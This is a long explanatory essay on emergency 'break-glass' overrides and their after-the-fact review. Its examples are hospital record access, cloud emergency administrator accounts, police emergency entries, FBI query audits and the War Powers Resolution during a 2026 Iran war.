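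The evidence check can also fail when the emergency is real. Someone who has just swallowed a dangerous number of pills may still have normal vital signs. A sensor may slip off, or an injury may prevent a fingerprint scan. The design adds at least three things that can break: the sensors, the biometric match and the separate authority. If each worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, clinicians would be denied access in about 3% of genuine emergencies. A disaster that cut the network would make failures more common.

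The design has no fallback for these cases. It could let the clinician declare an emergency and open, for an hour, a short summary of allergies, medicines and major conditions. A snooper could make the check fail on purpose, so reviewers should look at every use of the fallback. They could review only a sample of the overrides that had good medical evidence.

### Emergency administrator accounts

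A company's cloud administrator may have permission to fix a fault but no way to log in. Companies prepare for this by creating emergency administrator accounts, also called break-glass accounts.

Microsoft describes several ways administrators of Entra ID, its login service, can lose access. A phone network may fail, so nobody receives the codes needed to log in. The last person with full administrative power may leave the company. Approval rules can also lock everyone out if every administrator needs approval before using their powers and the only people who can give it need approval themselves.

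To prevent this, Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with permanent full powers, so that nobody has to approve their activation. The accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud and not depend on a company's own login service, which may have failed. They should also use a different login method from the administrators' everyday accounts. If administrators normally approve logins on their phones, for example, the emergency accounts could use a passkey on a physical security key. Companies should store the keys in fireproof safes in separate places.

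Many companies block logins that look risky, such as those from an unfamiliar device. Microsoft advises exempting emergency accounts from these rules, since an emergency login may well look unusual. An intruder who obtained one of the keys would then face fewer obstacles than with an ordinary account. Much of the protection therefore has to come from physical security and alerts.

Under Microsoft's instructions, a single login triggers the alert, which has the highest severity level and goes to other administrators by email or text message. After each use, a team should establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then check what the person did with the account.

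Regular drills show whether emergency accounts still work. *Lifeline or Liability*, a 2025 Practical 365 article, compares the accounts to a fire extinguisher, which is useful only if it is charged, within reach and tested. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and after changes such as the departure of IT staff. The drill should test the alerts as well as the login, and the organization should warn its security staff beforehand.

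Testing every 90 days may not be often enough. NVISO (2024), a security company, warned that from October 15, 2024, Microsoft would require a second proof of identity for logins to its main administration websites, even for emergency accounts. An account that relied on a long password in a safe would stop working there. A company that had last tested its accounts on October 1 would not have discovered the problem until December 30. Companies should also run a drill whenever their provider changes the login rules.

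Some companies may want to require two people to release an emergency credential, so that nobody can use it alone. Povey suggested studying such schemes for risky actions, but Microsoft's guidance does not call for one. A company could keep the security key in one safe and its PIN in another, and give different people access to each.

One of the keyholders may be unreachable in an emergency. Suppose each is available 80% of the time. If a company has two keyholders and needs both, it can use the account only 64% of the time. If it has four and needs any two, the figure rises to about 97%. These calculations assume that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons, but an earthquake could affect all four. The keyholders should therefore live in different places and have more than one way to communicate.

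Emergency accounts also need to be cleaned up after use, which Brucker and Petritsch list as the last of four steps in managing them, after creating them, distributing them and monitoring their use. The company should replace any password that someone has read from a sealed envelope, because that person could use it again. A physical key is harder to copy, but its PIN is no longer secret. Administrators should also look for accounts or permissions that the user created, since replacing the original credential would not disable them.

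### How break-glass systems fail

Four failures can affect both hospital overrides and emergency accounts.

| Failure | How it shows | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| The override is too hard to use | Failed drills, abandoned attempts, staff borrowing colleagues' logins | Fewer steps, regular drills and a fallback |
| The override is so easy that it replaces normal access | The same people override for the same routine tasks | Normal permission for those tasks, and a narrower override |
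| A shared account hides the invoker | The log names an account but no person | Individual accounts, or a record of who took the key |
| The invoker can alter the log | Missing entries, or copies that don't match | A second copy that the invoker cannot change |

An override that is too hard to use may look like a success, because low use can mean either that staff rarely need it or that they have given up on it. Drills and records of failed attempts help to show which is true. Managers should also ask staff what they did the last time they couldn't open a file. If they used a colleague's login, they are getting around the access limits in a way the hospital doesn't control.

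When people override too often, adding more warnings slows the response to real emergencies and doesn't fix the cause of the routine overrides. If nurses break the glass every night because the normal rules don't cover the night shift, the hospital should change those rules.

Removing routine overrides also makes review easier. Suppose staff make 1,000 overrides a month, 900 of them to see patients they have recently treated, and a reviewer has time to check 50, or 5%. If the hospital gives staff normal access to their recent patients, only 100 overrides remain, and the reviewer can check half of them. Nobody will then review the other 900 accesses as overrides, so the hospital still needs some checks on ordinary access.

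The advantage of shared accounts in an emergency is that any authorized person can use them. In 2024, Microsoft described its emergency accounts as not belonging to specific individuals. Its current guidance still starts from shared accounts but offers individual ones as an alternative, since they make people more accountable and let them work remotely. With individual accounts, a company with ten administrators would have ten powerful credentials to protect instead of two. A small company may do better with two shared accounts and a safe that records who opened it.

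Individual accounts are better than a shared emergency login for health records. Doctors already have their own logins, and HIPAA requires a unique identity for each user. A shared login would also remove the risk of being identified, which hospitals rely on to deter misuse when they cannot undo the harm.

Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. According to Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, break-glass access can go undetected if the audit log is compromised. An emergency administrator has nearly unlimited powers and may be able to delete entries or turn off alerts. Povey's prototype kept its log in an area that ordinary users could not open, but this would not stop someone with full control of the computer.

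A safer system immediately sends each log entry to a second system with different administrators. It can also number the entries so that a gap reveals a deletion. Alerts need to be fast too. Microsoft lets companies choose how often the software checks for emergency logins, and a long interval may give an intruder time to disable the alert before it reaches another administrator.

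## Reviewing the act afterwards

Even a tamper-proof log is of little use unless someone reads it. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a hospital where someone used an emergency room employee's login to view summary information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. That was about 63 times the roughly 12,100 records that other staff in the same job normally opened in that time. The hospital's software recorded all of it, which didn't stop the snooping but later helped the FBI identify the culprit.

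US rules cover both audit logs and their review. *Auditing actions on health information* (2015), a federal certification rule for health record software, requires that the software be unable to change, overwrite or delete what it has logged. HIPAA requires health care organizations to "regularly review" records such as audit logs, according to Bluesight's *Illuminating a Black Box in Healthcare*. Under that wording, each hospital decides who reviews the logs, how soon, and how many entries they read.

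### Choosing the reviewer and the timing

A reviewer who works closely with the person who used the override understands the job. The head of an emergency department can often tell quickly whether a doctor needed an old cardiology note. But the department head may also have reasons to be lenient, such as having drawn up the schedule that left staff without normal access, or needing that doctor on the next shift. An outsider has less reason to be lenient but will find the medical facts harder to judge.

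Many hospitals choose something in between. According to UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*, the hospital system's privacy office audits employees' access with software that combines personnel and clinical data to identify staff who opened the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbors or VIPs. A privacy office is independent of the ward but still belongs to the hospital, which may be reluctant to find a breach. One remedy is for a clinician to advise on whether the access was medically useful and for someone outside the department to make the decision.

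Independence also depends on who controls the evidence. FISC judges have life tenure, so no agency can remove them for an unwelcome ruling, but they usually hear only from the government. According to ODNI, a 2024 law requires the court to appoint attorneys to review applications for individual surveillance, so someone besides the judge also examines them.

A review can come too early or too late. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Daniel Fabbri, a Vanderbilt University researcher who founded a company that sells auditing software, gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient but writes the note 24 hours later. A reviewer who checked that evening would find no recorded reason for the access. A reviewer who waited six months would find the note, but the doctor might no longer remember the case, and a snooper could have kept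 looking at records in the meantime.

It makes sense to split the review in two. On the first day, someone checks whether the access is still open and whether to close it. In Australia, for example, emergency access to a health record lasts five days, so a review that begins on the sixth day is too late to shorten it. Judging whether the override was justified can wait a week or two, until the notes are complete.

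Reviewers also need more than the log. The log in Fabbri's early research had four main fields: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. To learn why the user opened the chart, a reviewer has to look at appointments, orders and notes. Reviewers should also read the reason the invoker gave at the time before they hear any later explanation, because people can fit a later explanation to what the records show.

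The burden of justification matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 overrides and finds 70 clearly justified, 5 clearly improper and 25 with no good evidence either way. The refusal rate is 30% if the invoker has to show that the override was justified, but 5% if the reviewer has to show that it was improper. Because staff behavior is the same in both cases, comparing two organizations' refusal rates can mislead unless the reader knows where each puts the burden.

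US courts make prosecutors prove that police faced an emergency, which is reasonable because the officers chose to act and know why. It might be fair for a hospital to require anyone who uses an emergency override to give a reason that can be checked against the records, and to refuse approval if they don't. Punishing them should require stronger evidence, because they may just have been too busy to write a note.

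### Judging by what the invoker could know

Reviewers usually know how the emergency ended, which the invoker did not know when they acted. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case about police use of force, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene rather than rely on hindsight. The same standard suits any override, with reviewers considering what the invoker knew and what they could easily have found out in the time available.

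Results are a poor guide to whether an entry was justified. Suppose one officer enters homes only when there is a 20% chance that someone inside is badly hurt, and that this chance is enough to justify going in. Every entry is justified, but the officer finds nobody badly hurt in four out of five. A second officer enters on hunches that are right 1% of the time. A reviewer who judged by results would condemn 80% of the first officer's entries and approve 1% of the second's.

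People find it hard to set aside what they have been told about an outcome when they judge how likely it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among students who were told no result.

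Hindsight matters in law because a court may have to decide whether someone should have foreseen a danger. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said the risk was high enough to justify it. Another group read that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group was warned about hindsight and did no better.

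A related error, outcome bias, affects how people rate a decision even when nobody asks them about probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that students rated a surgeon's decision to operate more highly when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions.

Expert reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when the injury is permanent. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and showed each reviewer one of the two versions. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by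 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

Judging by results can therefore excuse bad decisions and penalize good ones. A nurse who opens a stranger's chart out of curiosity and happens to notice a dangerous allergy may be thanked, while a doctor who makes a sensible override may be accused of wrongdoing if the patient dies. If staff learn that reviewers judge this way, they have a reason to avoid the override in the cases most likely to end badly, which are often the ones that need it most.

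Some evidence suggests that reviewers can judge an act without being swayed by its outcome. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) gave hundreds of US judges descriptions of searches. Judges who knew that police had found evidence thought such a find was more predictable, but their rulings on probable cause were similar to those of judges deciding whether to issue a warrant. Detailed case law on probable cause may have helped them focus on the facts, and a hospital reviewer with only a general sense of what is appropriate lacks that guidance.

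Since a warning didn't help in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, it seems better to withhold the outcome from the reviewer. An assistant could prepare a file that ends at the moment of the override, and the reviewer would write down a decision based on that file before learning what happened. This takes some staff time, but a hospital could reserve it for disputed cases and those with a bad outcome.

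The assistant should not remove all information that emerged after the act. If a nurse claimed that a patient was in cardiac arrest and the hospital has no trace of any such patient, that is evidence about whether the nurse was telling the truth. Results also become informative over many cases. If the officer's grounds really give a 20% chance that someone is hurt, the officer should find someone hurt in about 10 of 50 entries, and the chance of finding no more than one is about 1 in 5,000. An officer who finds no more than one is probably entering on weaker grounds than the reports suggest.

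Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, suggests asking how likely a colleague would have been to make the same choice in the same circumstances. This directs attention away from the result and helps distinguish a reckless individual from a system that pushes everyone toward the same shortcut. But if the whole ward overrides for convenience, the answer will be "very likely". That may be a reason not to blame one nurse, but it doesn't justify approving the access.

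### Every use or a sample

Reviewing every use is expensive, so many organizations check a sample. How well this works depends on how often someone misuses the override. Suppose a hospital reviews a random 5% of uses and the reviewer always recognizes misuse. Someone who misuses the override once has a 5% chance of being caught. Someone who does it 20 times escapes only if all 20 uses stay out of the sample, so the chance of catching them at least once is

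1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the reviewer recognizes only half of the misuse in the sample, the chance of catching each misuse falls to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the same person at least once in 20 misuses falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. In general, if a share p of uses is reviewed and the reviewer recognizes misuse with probability a, the chance of catching at least one of n misuses is 1 − (1 − pa)ⁿ.

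| Share reviewed | Misuse recognized | Caught after 1 misuse | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 5% | Half the time | 2.5% | 12% | 40% |
| 20% | Always | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 20% | Half the time | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 100% | Half the time | 50% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Sampling can thus deter habitual snoops, but it does little to deter someone who wants to look at a single record, such as a former spouse's. Examining every use isn't enough either if reviewers recognize misuse only half the time. Where one act can do serious harm, a designer needs to have every use reviewed and give reviewers enough information to recognize misuse.

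The formula assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognizing each misuse. In practice, a snooper may have one good excuse and use it every time. If half of all snoopers have an excuse that always works and the other half have none, the 40% in the table falls to 32%, which is half of the 64% chance of catching a snooper with no excuse.

It also matters whether the hospital samples employees or individual uses. If it picks 5% of employees and reads everything they did, someone with 20 misuses has only a 5% chance of being picked. Sampling individual uses spreads the risk of review over everyone. Reading one person's whole history is more useful as a second step, after a single use has raised doubts.

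Reviewers can also use a random sample to estimate how common misuse is, though small samples leave wide margins of error. If a reviewer checks 50 random overrides and finds no misuse, the true rate could still be almost 6%, since at that rate there would be no misuse in the sample about one time in 20.

Reviewers can find more misuse by concentrating on suspicious cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 overrides a month and time to review 50. Its software flags 100 overrides, 30 of which are misuse, and misses another 9 among the remaining 900. A random sample of 50 would contain about 2 misuses on average. If the reviewers checked only flagged cases, they would find about 15. But they would never look at the other 900, so anyone who worked out what triggers a flag could avoid review.

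*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models the review of alerts as a game between an auditor and people who want to misuse a database. Alerts come in several types, each type takes some time to audit, and the auditor has limited time. If the auditor always starts with alerts about VIPs and runs out of time before reaching those about neighbors, an attacker can safely look up a neighbor. The researchers propose choosing the order at random, with probabilities calculated to leave the attacker no safe option. Finding the best policy is computationally hard, so they developed approximate methods and tested them on artificial data and on real data from health care and finance.

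Suppose there are 10 VIP alerts, 10 alerts of another type, and time to audit only 10. If the auditor always starts with VIP alerts, all of them are reviewed and none of the others are. If the auditor tosses a coin each day to decide which type comes first, every alert has a 50% chance of review. An auditor who thinks VIP snooping does more harm can weight the coin towards VIP alerts. Randomizing the order works only if the people choosing what to misuse can't learn the day's order in advance.

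### Explaining legitimate access automatically

Many hospital employees are also patients, so a rule that flags anyone who opens a co-worker's chart will catch the nurse who treats a colleague as well as the nurse who snoops on one. *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, a Vanderbilt master's thesis by Hedda, criticizes such flagging systems for relying on rules fixed in advance and ignoring statistical patterns in the records. The thesis proposes a machine-learning model that uses clinical context and is trained on labeled examples, and reports that the model identified suspicious behavior effectively. If the labels come from past investigations, the model may learn to find the sort of misuse that investigators were already looking for.

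Another approach is to identify the legitimate accesses first. Hospital databases usually contain the reason someone opened a chart, though not in the access log. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, used software to look for a chain of database entries connecting the patient to the user. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her chart. If Nurse Nick works with Dr. Dave, the same appointment can explain why Nick opened it too. Reviewers would then need to examine only the accesses for which the software found no chain.

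The researchers tested this on one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Reviewing each access for one minute would take 75,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for nearly 1,900 people.

Simple templates for appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained about 90% of the accesses in the log. Most of these were repeat accesses, where the same user had opened the same chart before. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at first accesses, the other templates explained 11%. The database typically listed the doctor in charge but not the nurses and others who worked on the case.

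To fill the gap, the software grouped people who tended to open the same charts. One group clearly matched the cancer center, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week. The researchers formed the groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh. With the groups included, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses that day.

The researchers also tested whether the software would explain accesses that had never happened, by mixing the real log with a fake one of the same size that paired users and patients at random. In an early version, about 93% of the first accesses that the groups helped to explain were real. After they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, this fell to 66%. More data and longer chains explained more of the real log but also made it easier to connect people who had nothing to do with each other.

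The test was probably too easy, because snoops don't choose patients at random. They look up colleagues, relatives and neighbors, who may well have been treated by someone they work with. Counting repeat accesses as explained also creates a loophole, because even if a snoop's first look at a chart goes unexplained, every later look would count as explained.

If the 94% figure held for the whole week, about 270,000 accesses would remain to review. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, tried to reduce the number further by adding patients' diagnoses, which can explain why a particular kind of specialist opened a chart. A slide that Fabbri presented in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) put the share that software could filter out at 95–99%, but the slide was promoting his company's product.

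Break-glass access is a difficult case for these tools. At Michigan, anesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital were among the departments with the most unexplained accesses. People who answer urgent calls often have no earlier connection to the patient, so an honest override can look like snooping. The software is more useful here for clearing accesses than for accusing anyone, and hospitals should run it only after staff have written their notes.

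Software that filters out the overrides it can explain can still save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 overrides are misuse, and the software explains 90% of the honest ones and wrongly explains 5 of the 20. People would then have 113 left to examine, including 15 misuses. A reviewer with time to check 50 of these at random would find between 6 and 7 misuses on average, compared with 1 if the 50 were drawn from all 1,000. The reviewer would have no chance of finding the 5 wrongly explained misuses without also checking a few explained cases at random.

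The evidence for all these methods is still limited. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists several gaps in the early research, including logs with little context, studies confined to a single provider and a lack of validated measures. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers rarely test their methods on real audit logs. A hospital that buys such software should test it on cases its own staff have already investigated.

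### The 180-day audit of FBI queries

Reviewing every act is practical when there are few enough of them. The FBI receives part of what the government collects under Section 702, including messages between foreigners and Americans, and can search it for a particular American, for example by name or email address. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

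This is stricter than an emergency override because an FBI employee must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or attorney before the search. By ODNI's count, the FBI used 57,094 different search terms in the year ending in November 2023, 5,518 the following year and 7,413 the year after.

The new law cannot explain the whole 90% drop. It took effect nearly five months into the 2024 reporting year. At the previous year's pace, the FBI would already have used about 22,000 terms by then, four times the actual total for the full year. Most of the decline must have begun earlier, and ODNI says the law partly codified measures the FBI had already adopted. ODNI attributes the low numbers to technical and policy controls and to caution among employees.

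The decline also made a full audit more practical. If a lawyer needed half an hour to review each term, the 2025 total would take about 3,700 hours, or a year's work for two people. The 2023 total would have taken 16 people a year. The real workload is larger, because ODNI counts each term only once, no matter how many times the FBI uses it.

When the FBI runs a batch of 50 queries and only one concerns an American, its system treats all 50 as queries about Americans, so the rules on justification apply to the whole batch. An attorney must approve each batch in advance except in an emergency. In the year to November 2025, the FBI ran 3,486 approved queries this way and never used the emergency exception. Apparently, either advance approval was fast enough or no emergency arose.

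ODNI reports some results of the Justice Department's reviews. The 2024 law generally bans searches meant only to find evidence of crime, with exceptions for legal disclosure duties and threats to life. The FBI ran 1,081 such searches in the year to November 2025, all to meet disclosure duties. Department lawyers who sampled queries at FBI field offices found none that employees had failed to label. They had judged one search from the year before improper, a routine background check that an employee ran before the law passed.

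These results are good but narrow. They show that employees labeled one type of search correctly, which is easier to check than whether each of the other searches had a sound factual basis. To assess that, the public would need the refusal rate for the full audit, broken down by reason. The government should be able to produce this figure because it must report every violation it identifies to the FISC and to Congress.

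The deadline is also so long that auditors might not examine a search made on January 1 until June 30. An employee who made one improper search a week could make about 25 more by then. Prior approval reduces that risk for the FBI. An override has no prior approval, so it would need a much shorter deadline to provide the same protection.

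## Enforcing a refusal after the act is done

A reviewer who finds that an override was unjustified is too late to prevent it and can only try to stop whatever is still going on, undo some of the harm or hold someone accountable for it. The table shows what the four main remedies can do.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and reversing the act | Harm still to come, and changes that someone can undo | Injuries, deaths, and what people have already read or heard |
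| Barring use of the results | The advantage the invoker gained | The intrusion itself |
| Compensating the victim | Losses that money can cover | Other losses, and victims who never find out or can't sue |
| Punishing the invoker | Nothing directly, though it may deter others | The victim's loss |

Stopping and reversing works less well for information than for a changed computer file, because officials can't be made to forget what they learned. FISA does limit the use of what officials heard without a court order, and the EU's AI Act requires police to delete the results of some unapproved face recognition.

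Remedies also affect the next person who considers using the override. Suppose an unjustified act would bring the invoker a gain of B, and the reviewer will refuse to approve it with probability p. A refusal takes back a share v of the gain and costs the invoker a further penalty F. The act does not pay if

p(vB + F) > B.

If the gain B is 10, the probability of refusal p is 0.5 and a refusal takes back the whole gain, the penalty must exceed 10 to deter the act. If a refusal takes back nothing, the penalty must exceed 20. With no penalty, the person acting can still expect to gain unless refusal is certain and takes back everything. Few officers or doctors make this calculation, but it suggests that taking back the gain is rarely enough by itself to deter the act.

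### Excluding evidence

The Fourth Amendment contains no remedy for unreasonable searches. US courts therefore created the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained by violating the amendment. The rule is meant to deter police from further violations, not to compensate the person they searched.

*Kentucky v. King*, in which police kicked in the door of the wrong apartment, ended with this remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 2012, more than six years after the entry, Kentucky's supreme court held that prosecutors had not proved an emergency. The court reasoned that the sounds the officers described could have been ordinary household noise. Prosecutors could no longer use the drugs against Hollis King.

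Arthur Lange, the driver whom an officer followed into his garage, won in the U.S. Supreme Court but could not get the evidence excluded. When the case returned to California, prosecutors dropped their claim of an emergency and argued that the officer had relied on a 1989 state decision that allowed police to chase misdemeanor suspects into their homes. The California Court of Appeal agreed in *People v. Lange* (2021) and allowed the evidence.

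The court applied the good-faith exception, which the U.S. Supreme Court created in 1984 for officers who reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be defective. In 2011 the Supreme Court extended it to officers who follow a binding court decision that is later overruled. Excluding evidence in such cases would not deter misconduct, since the officers did what judges had allowed.

The exception does not excuse every mistake. The California Supreme Court refused to apply it when a parole officer and police searched a man's motel room because they wrongly believed he was on parole. But the exception can leave a defendant who successfully challenges a bad precedent with no benefit, and a blog post about the later Lange decision, *People v. Lange* (2021), asks why anyone would bring a challenge on those terms. Lange got no benefit from the correction in that prosecution, but later defendants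 do benefit because California officers can no longer rely on the 1989 rule.

Lange won no relief for the entry in his criminal case, but a civil court had granted his separate petition against California's Department of Motor Vehicles in January 2018, according to the *Petition Appendix* (2020) that his lawyers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court. The judge found the arrest unlawful because the officer knew only about the loud music and the honking, and nothing showed that Lange knew the officer was following him.

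Exclusion also does nothing for people the police search but never charge. In the earlier invented example, only 5 of the 140 unlawful entries led to charges, so excluding the evidence in all 5 cases would address fewer than 4% of the entries.

### Lawsuits and punishment

Someone who faces no charge has to sue to get a remedy. Section 1983, a federal law, lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Damages can cover a broken door or a hospital bill, but it is hard to set an amount for ten frightening minutes with police in the house.

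The main obstacle is qualified immunity, which protects an official from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was illegal. In *Stanton v. Sims* (2013), a California officer chasing a misdemeanor suspect kicked open a gate and injured Drendolyn Sims, who was standing behind it in her own yard. A federal appeals court let Sims sue. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, finding it "especially troubling" to hold an officer personally liable for actions that local courts had called lawful.

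The justices did not decide whether the officer had violated the Constitution. Judges may grant immunity without answering that question, which leaves the law no clearer for the next officer or victim. The good-faith exception can thus protect an entry in the criminal case, and qualified immunity can protect the same entry in the civil one. Both have a reasonable basis, since it seems unfair to penalize an officer for following the law as it stood. But together they can mean that only the person whose home was entered bears any consequence of an unlawful entry.

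Even a successful lawsuit seldom punishes the officer. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases against large police departments. Their employers paid almost all the rest. This helps victims, because a city can afford damages that an officer cannot, but any deterrent effect then depends on whether the city disciplines or retrains its officers.

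Directly punishing the person who invoked the override would deter more misuse, but it would also deter honest rescues. An officer who could go to prison for a reasonable mistake might wait outside while someone bled to death. Severe penalties make the most sense for people who invented the emergency or hid what they did.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Retroactive approval is weakest when the act is irreversible. Compensation may still help the survivors, but otherwise a refusal can work only by imposing a loss on whoever invoked the override.

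Irreversibility also makes a refusal less likely. A reviewer who refuses before an act may save someone's life, but one who refuses afterwards cannot undo the harm and may provoke a conflict with a powerful official. In the formula above, v and p can both be low for the gravest acts, so F would have to be very large.

War is the extreme case. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and in 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto to control presidents who fight without its permission. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, sets out how its deadlines work:

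1. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation that clearly indicates they will soon be involved in hostilities.
2. The president must end the use of those forces within 60 days after the report, or after the date it was due if that is earlier, unless Congress has authorized the fighting.
3. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw.

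Congress can also order a withdrawal sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto.

On paper this design is strict. As with FISA's seven-day limit, inaction counts as refusal, so the president has to stop if Congress does nothing. But FISA's period starts when an official signs an authorization, whereas this one depends on whether there are "hostilities", a word that Congress did not define and presidents interpret for themselves.

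### How presidents have read "hostilities"

Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, an article in a newsletter about presidential power, describes two ways presidents have avoided the resolution's 60-day deadline. One is to claim that the fighting is too limited to count as hostilities. The Reagan administration appeared to take this view of Lebanon in 1983, even after hostile fire had killed Marines there. In 2011 the Obama administration was still bombing Libya when the 60 days ran out. It argued that the bombing did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. In late 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs, on the grounds that the crews could not shoot back at US forces.

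The other way is to divide a long conflict into short ones. If a president reports a new incident every 50 days, a 60-day limit never takes effect. During the "Tanker War" of 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported several clashes with Iran separately and often described each as closed, so the 60-day count kept restarting. Anderson notes that President Joe Biden used the same approach for air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

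The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, tested the law on a much larger scale. President Donald Trump reported it on March 2, so the deadline was May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on April 7 (Roll Call, 2026).

There are good reasons to reject that argument. The law covers forces likely to be fighting soon, as well as those already fighting. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 it fired on an Iranian ship to disable its engine. Participants in a Brookings discussion pointed out that the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war as early as the Civil War. Earlier presidents filed public reports when they claimed that each clash was separate, but the administration filed none on these later incidents.

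Fighting resumed on July 7. Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10, which his administration regarded as opening a new 60-day period. Even by that count, the period ended in early September, and Trump was still pursuing the war in late November.

### Why Congress finds it hard to refuse

Congress can respond by ordering a withdrawal, but *INS v. Chadha* (1983) weakened that power. In that immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. As Anderson explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), most lawyers think this makes the War Powers Resolution's concurrent resolutions unenforceable. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, disagrees, noting that some eminent scholars consider them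 binding and that no court has struck the provision down.

If the usual view is right, Congress needs a joint resolution to end a war, and the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep a war going when a majority opposes it, even though the law was supposed to end a war unless a majority approved it.

In the first week of the 2026 Iran war, the Senate rejected a war powers resolution by 47 votes to 53, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). A sixth attempt failed 47–50 on the eve of the deadline. But the war became less popular, and on June 3 the House voted 215–208 for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw. The Senate passed it 50–48 on June 23, according to Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026). It was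 the first time the two chambers had completed a concurrent resolution under the 1973 procedures.

The White House replied that the resolution lacked the force of law, and Trump did not comply. The majority was also fragile. The Senate rejected another Iran measure one day later, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects measure to restrict Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). The Senate rejected further resolutions 49–50 on September 24 and 48–51 on November 19. The House had passed the second of these in September, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

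Members of Congress find it hard to vote no once a war has started. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters before the deadline that Congress would not announce that it was "one second past 60 days, everybody come home", PBS reported. Congress controls the money, but cutting it off could endanger troops already in the field. When Democrats considered a cutoff during the Iraq war, they found they could not end operations at once and needed a long withdrawal, according to Fox News.

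Members also fear their own party's voters. In January 2026, after US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, two Republican senators backed a resolution to limit further action there. They changed their votes days later, after Trump wrote that they "should never be elected to office again" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), though they obtained some concessions. Vice President JD Vance then broke a tie to defeat the resolution (DeCamp, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026). In June 2025, the Senate also declined to advance a resolution on earlier strikes on Iran.

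Meanwhile, the war kept causing deaths and injuries that no vote in Congress could undo. It had killed 13 American service members and injured 404 by May, according to News From The States. By July the death toll had reached 18, including four soldiers who died in a single week, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. John Larson. Those four might have lived if Trump had obeyed the June resolution, and an earlier vote could have saved more.

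The refusal may still have some legal effect. Presidents' lawyers defend military action partly by citing Congress's past acceptance of it, and a vote against a war undermines that argument. Some judges have also said that they might decide a war powers case if Congress as a whole had clearly opposed the president. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, filed such a case in September 2026. But courts have never enforced the War Powers Resolution, and a plaintiff must first show a personal injury that a judge can remedy. One proposal in Congress would help with that problem by requiring the Speaker of the House to sue.

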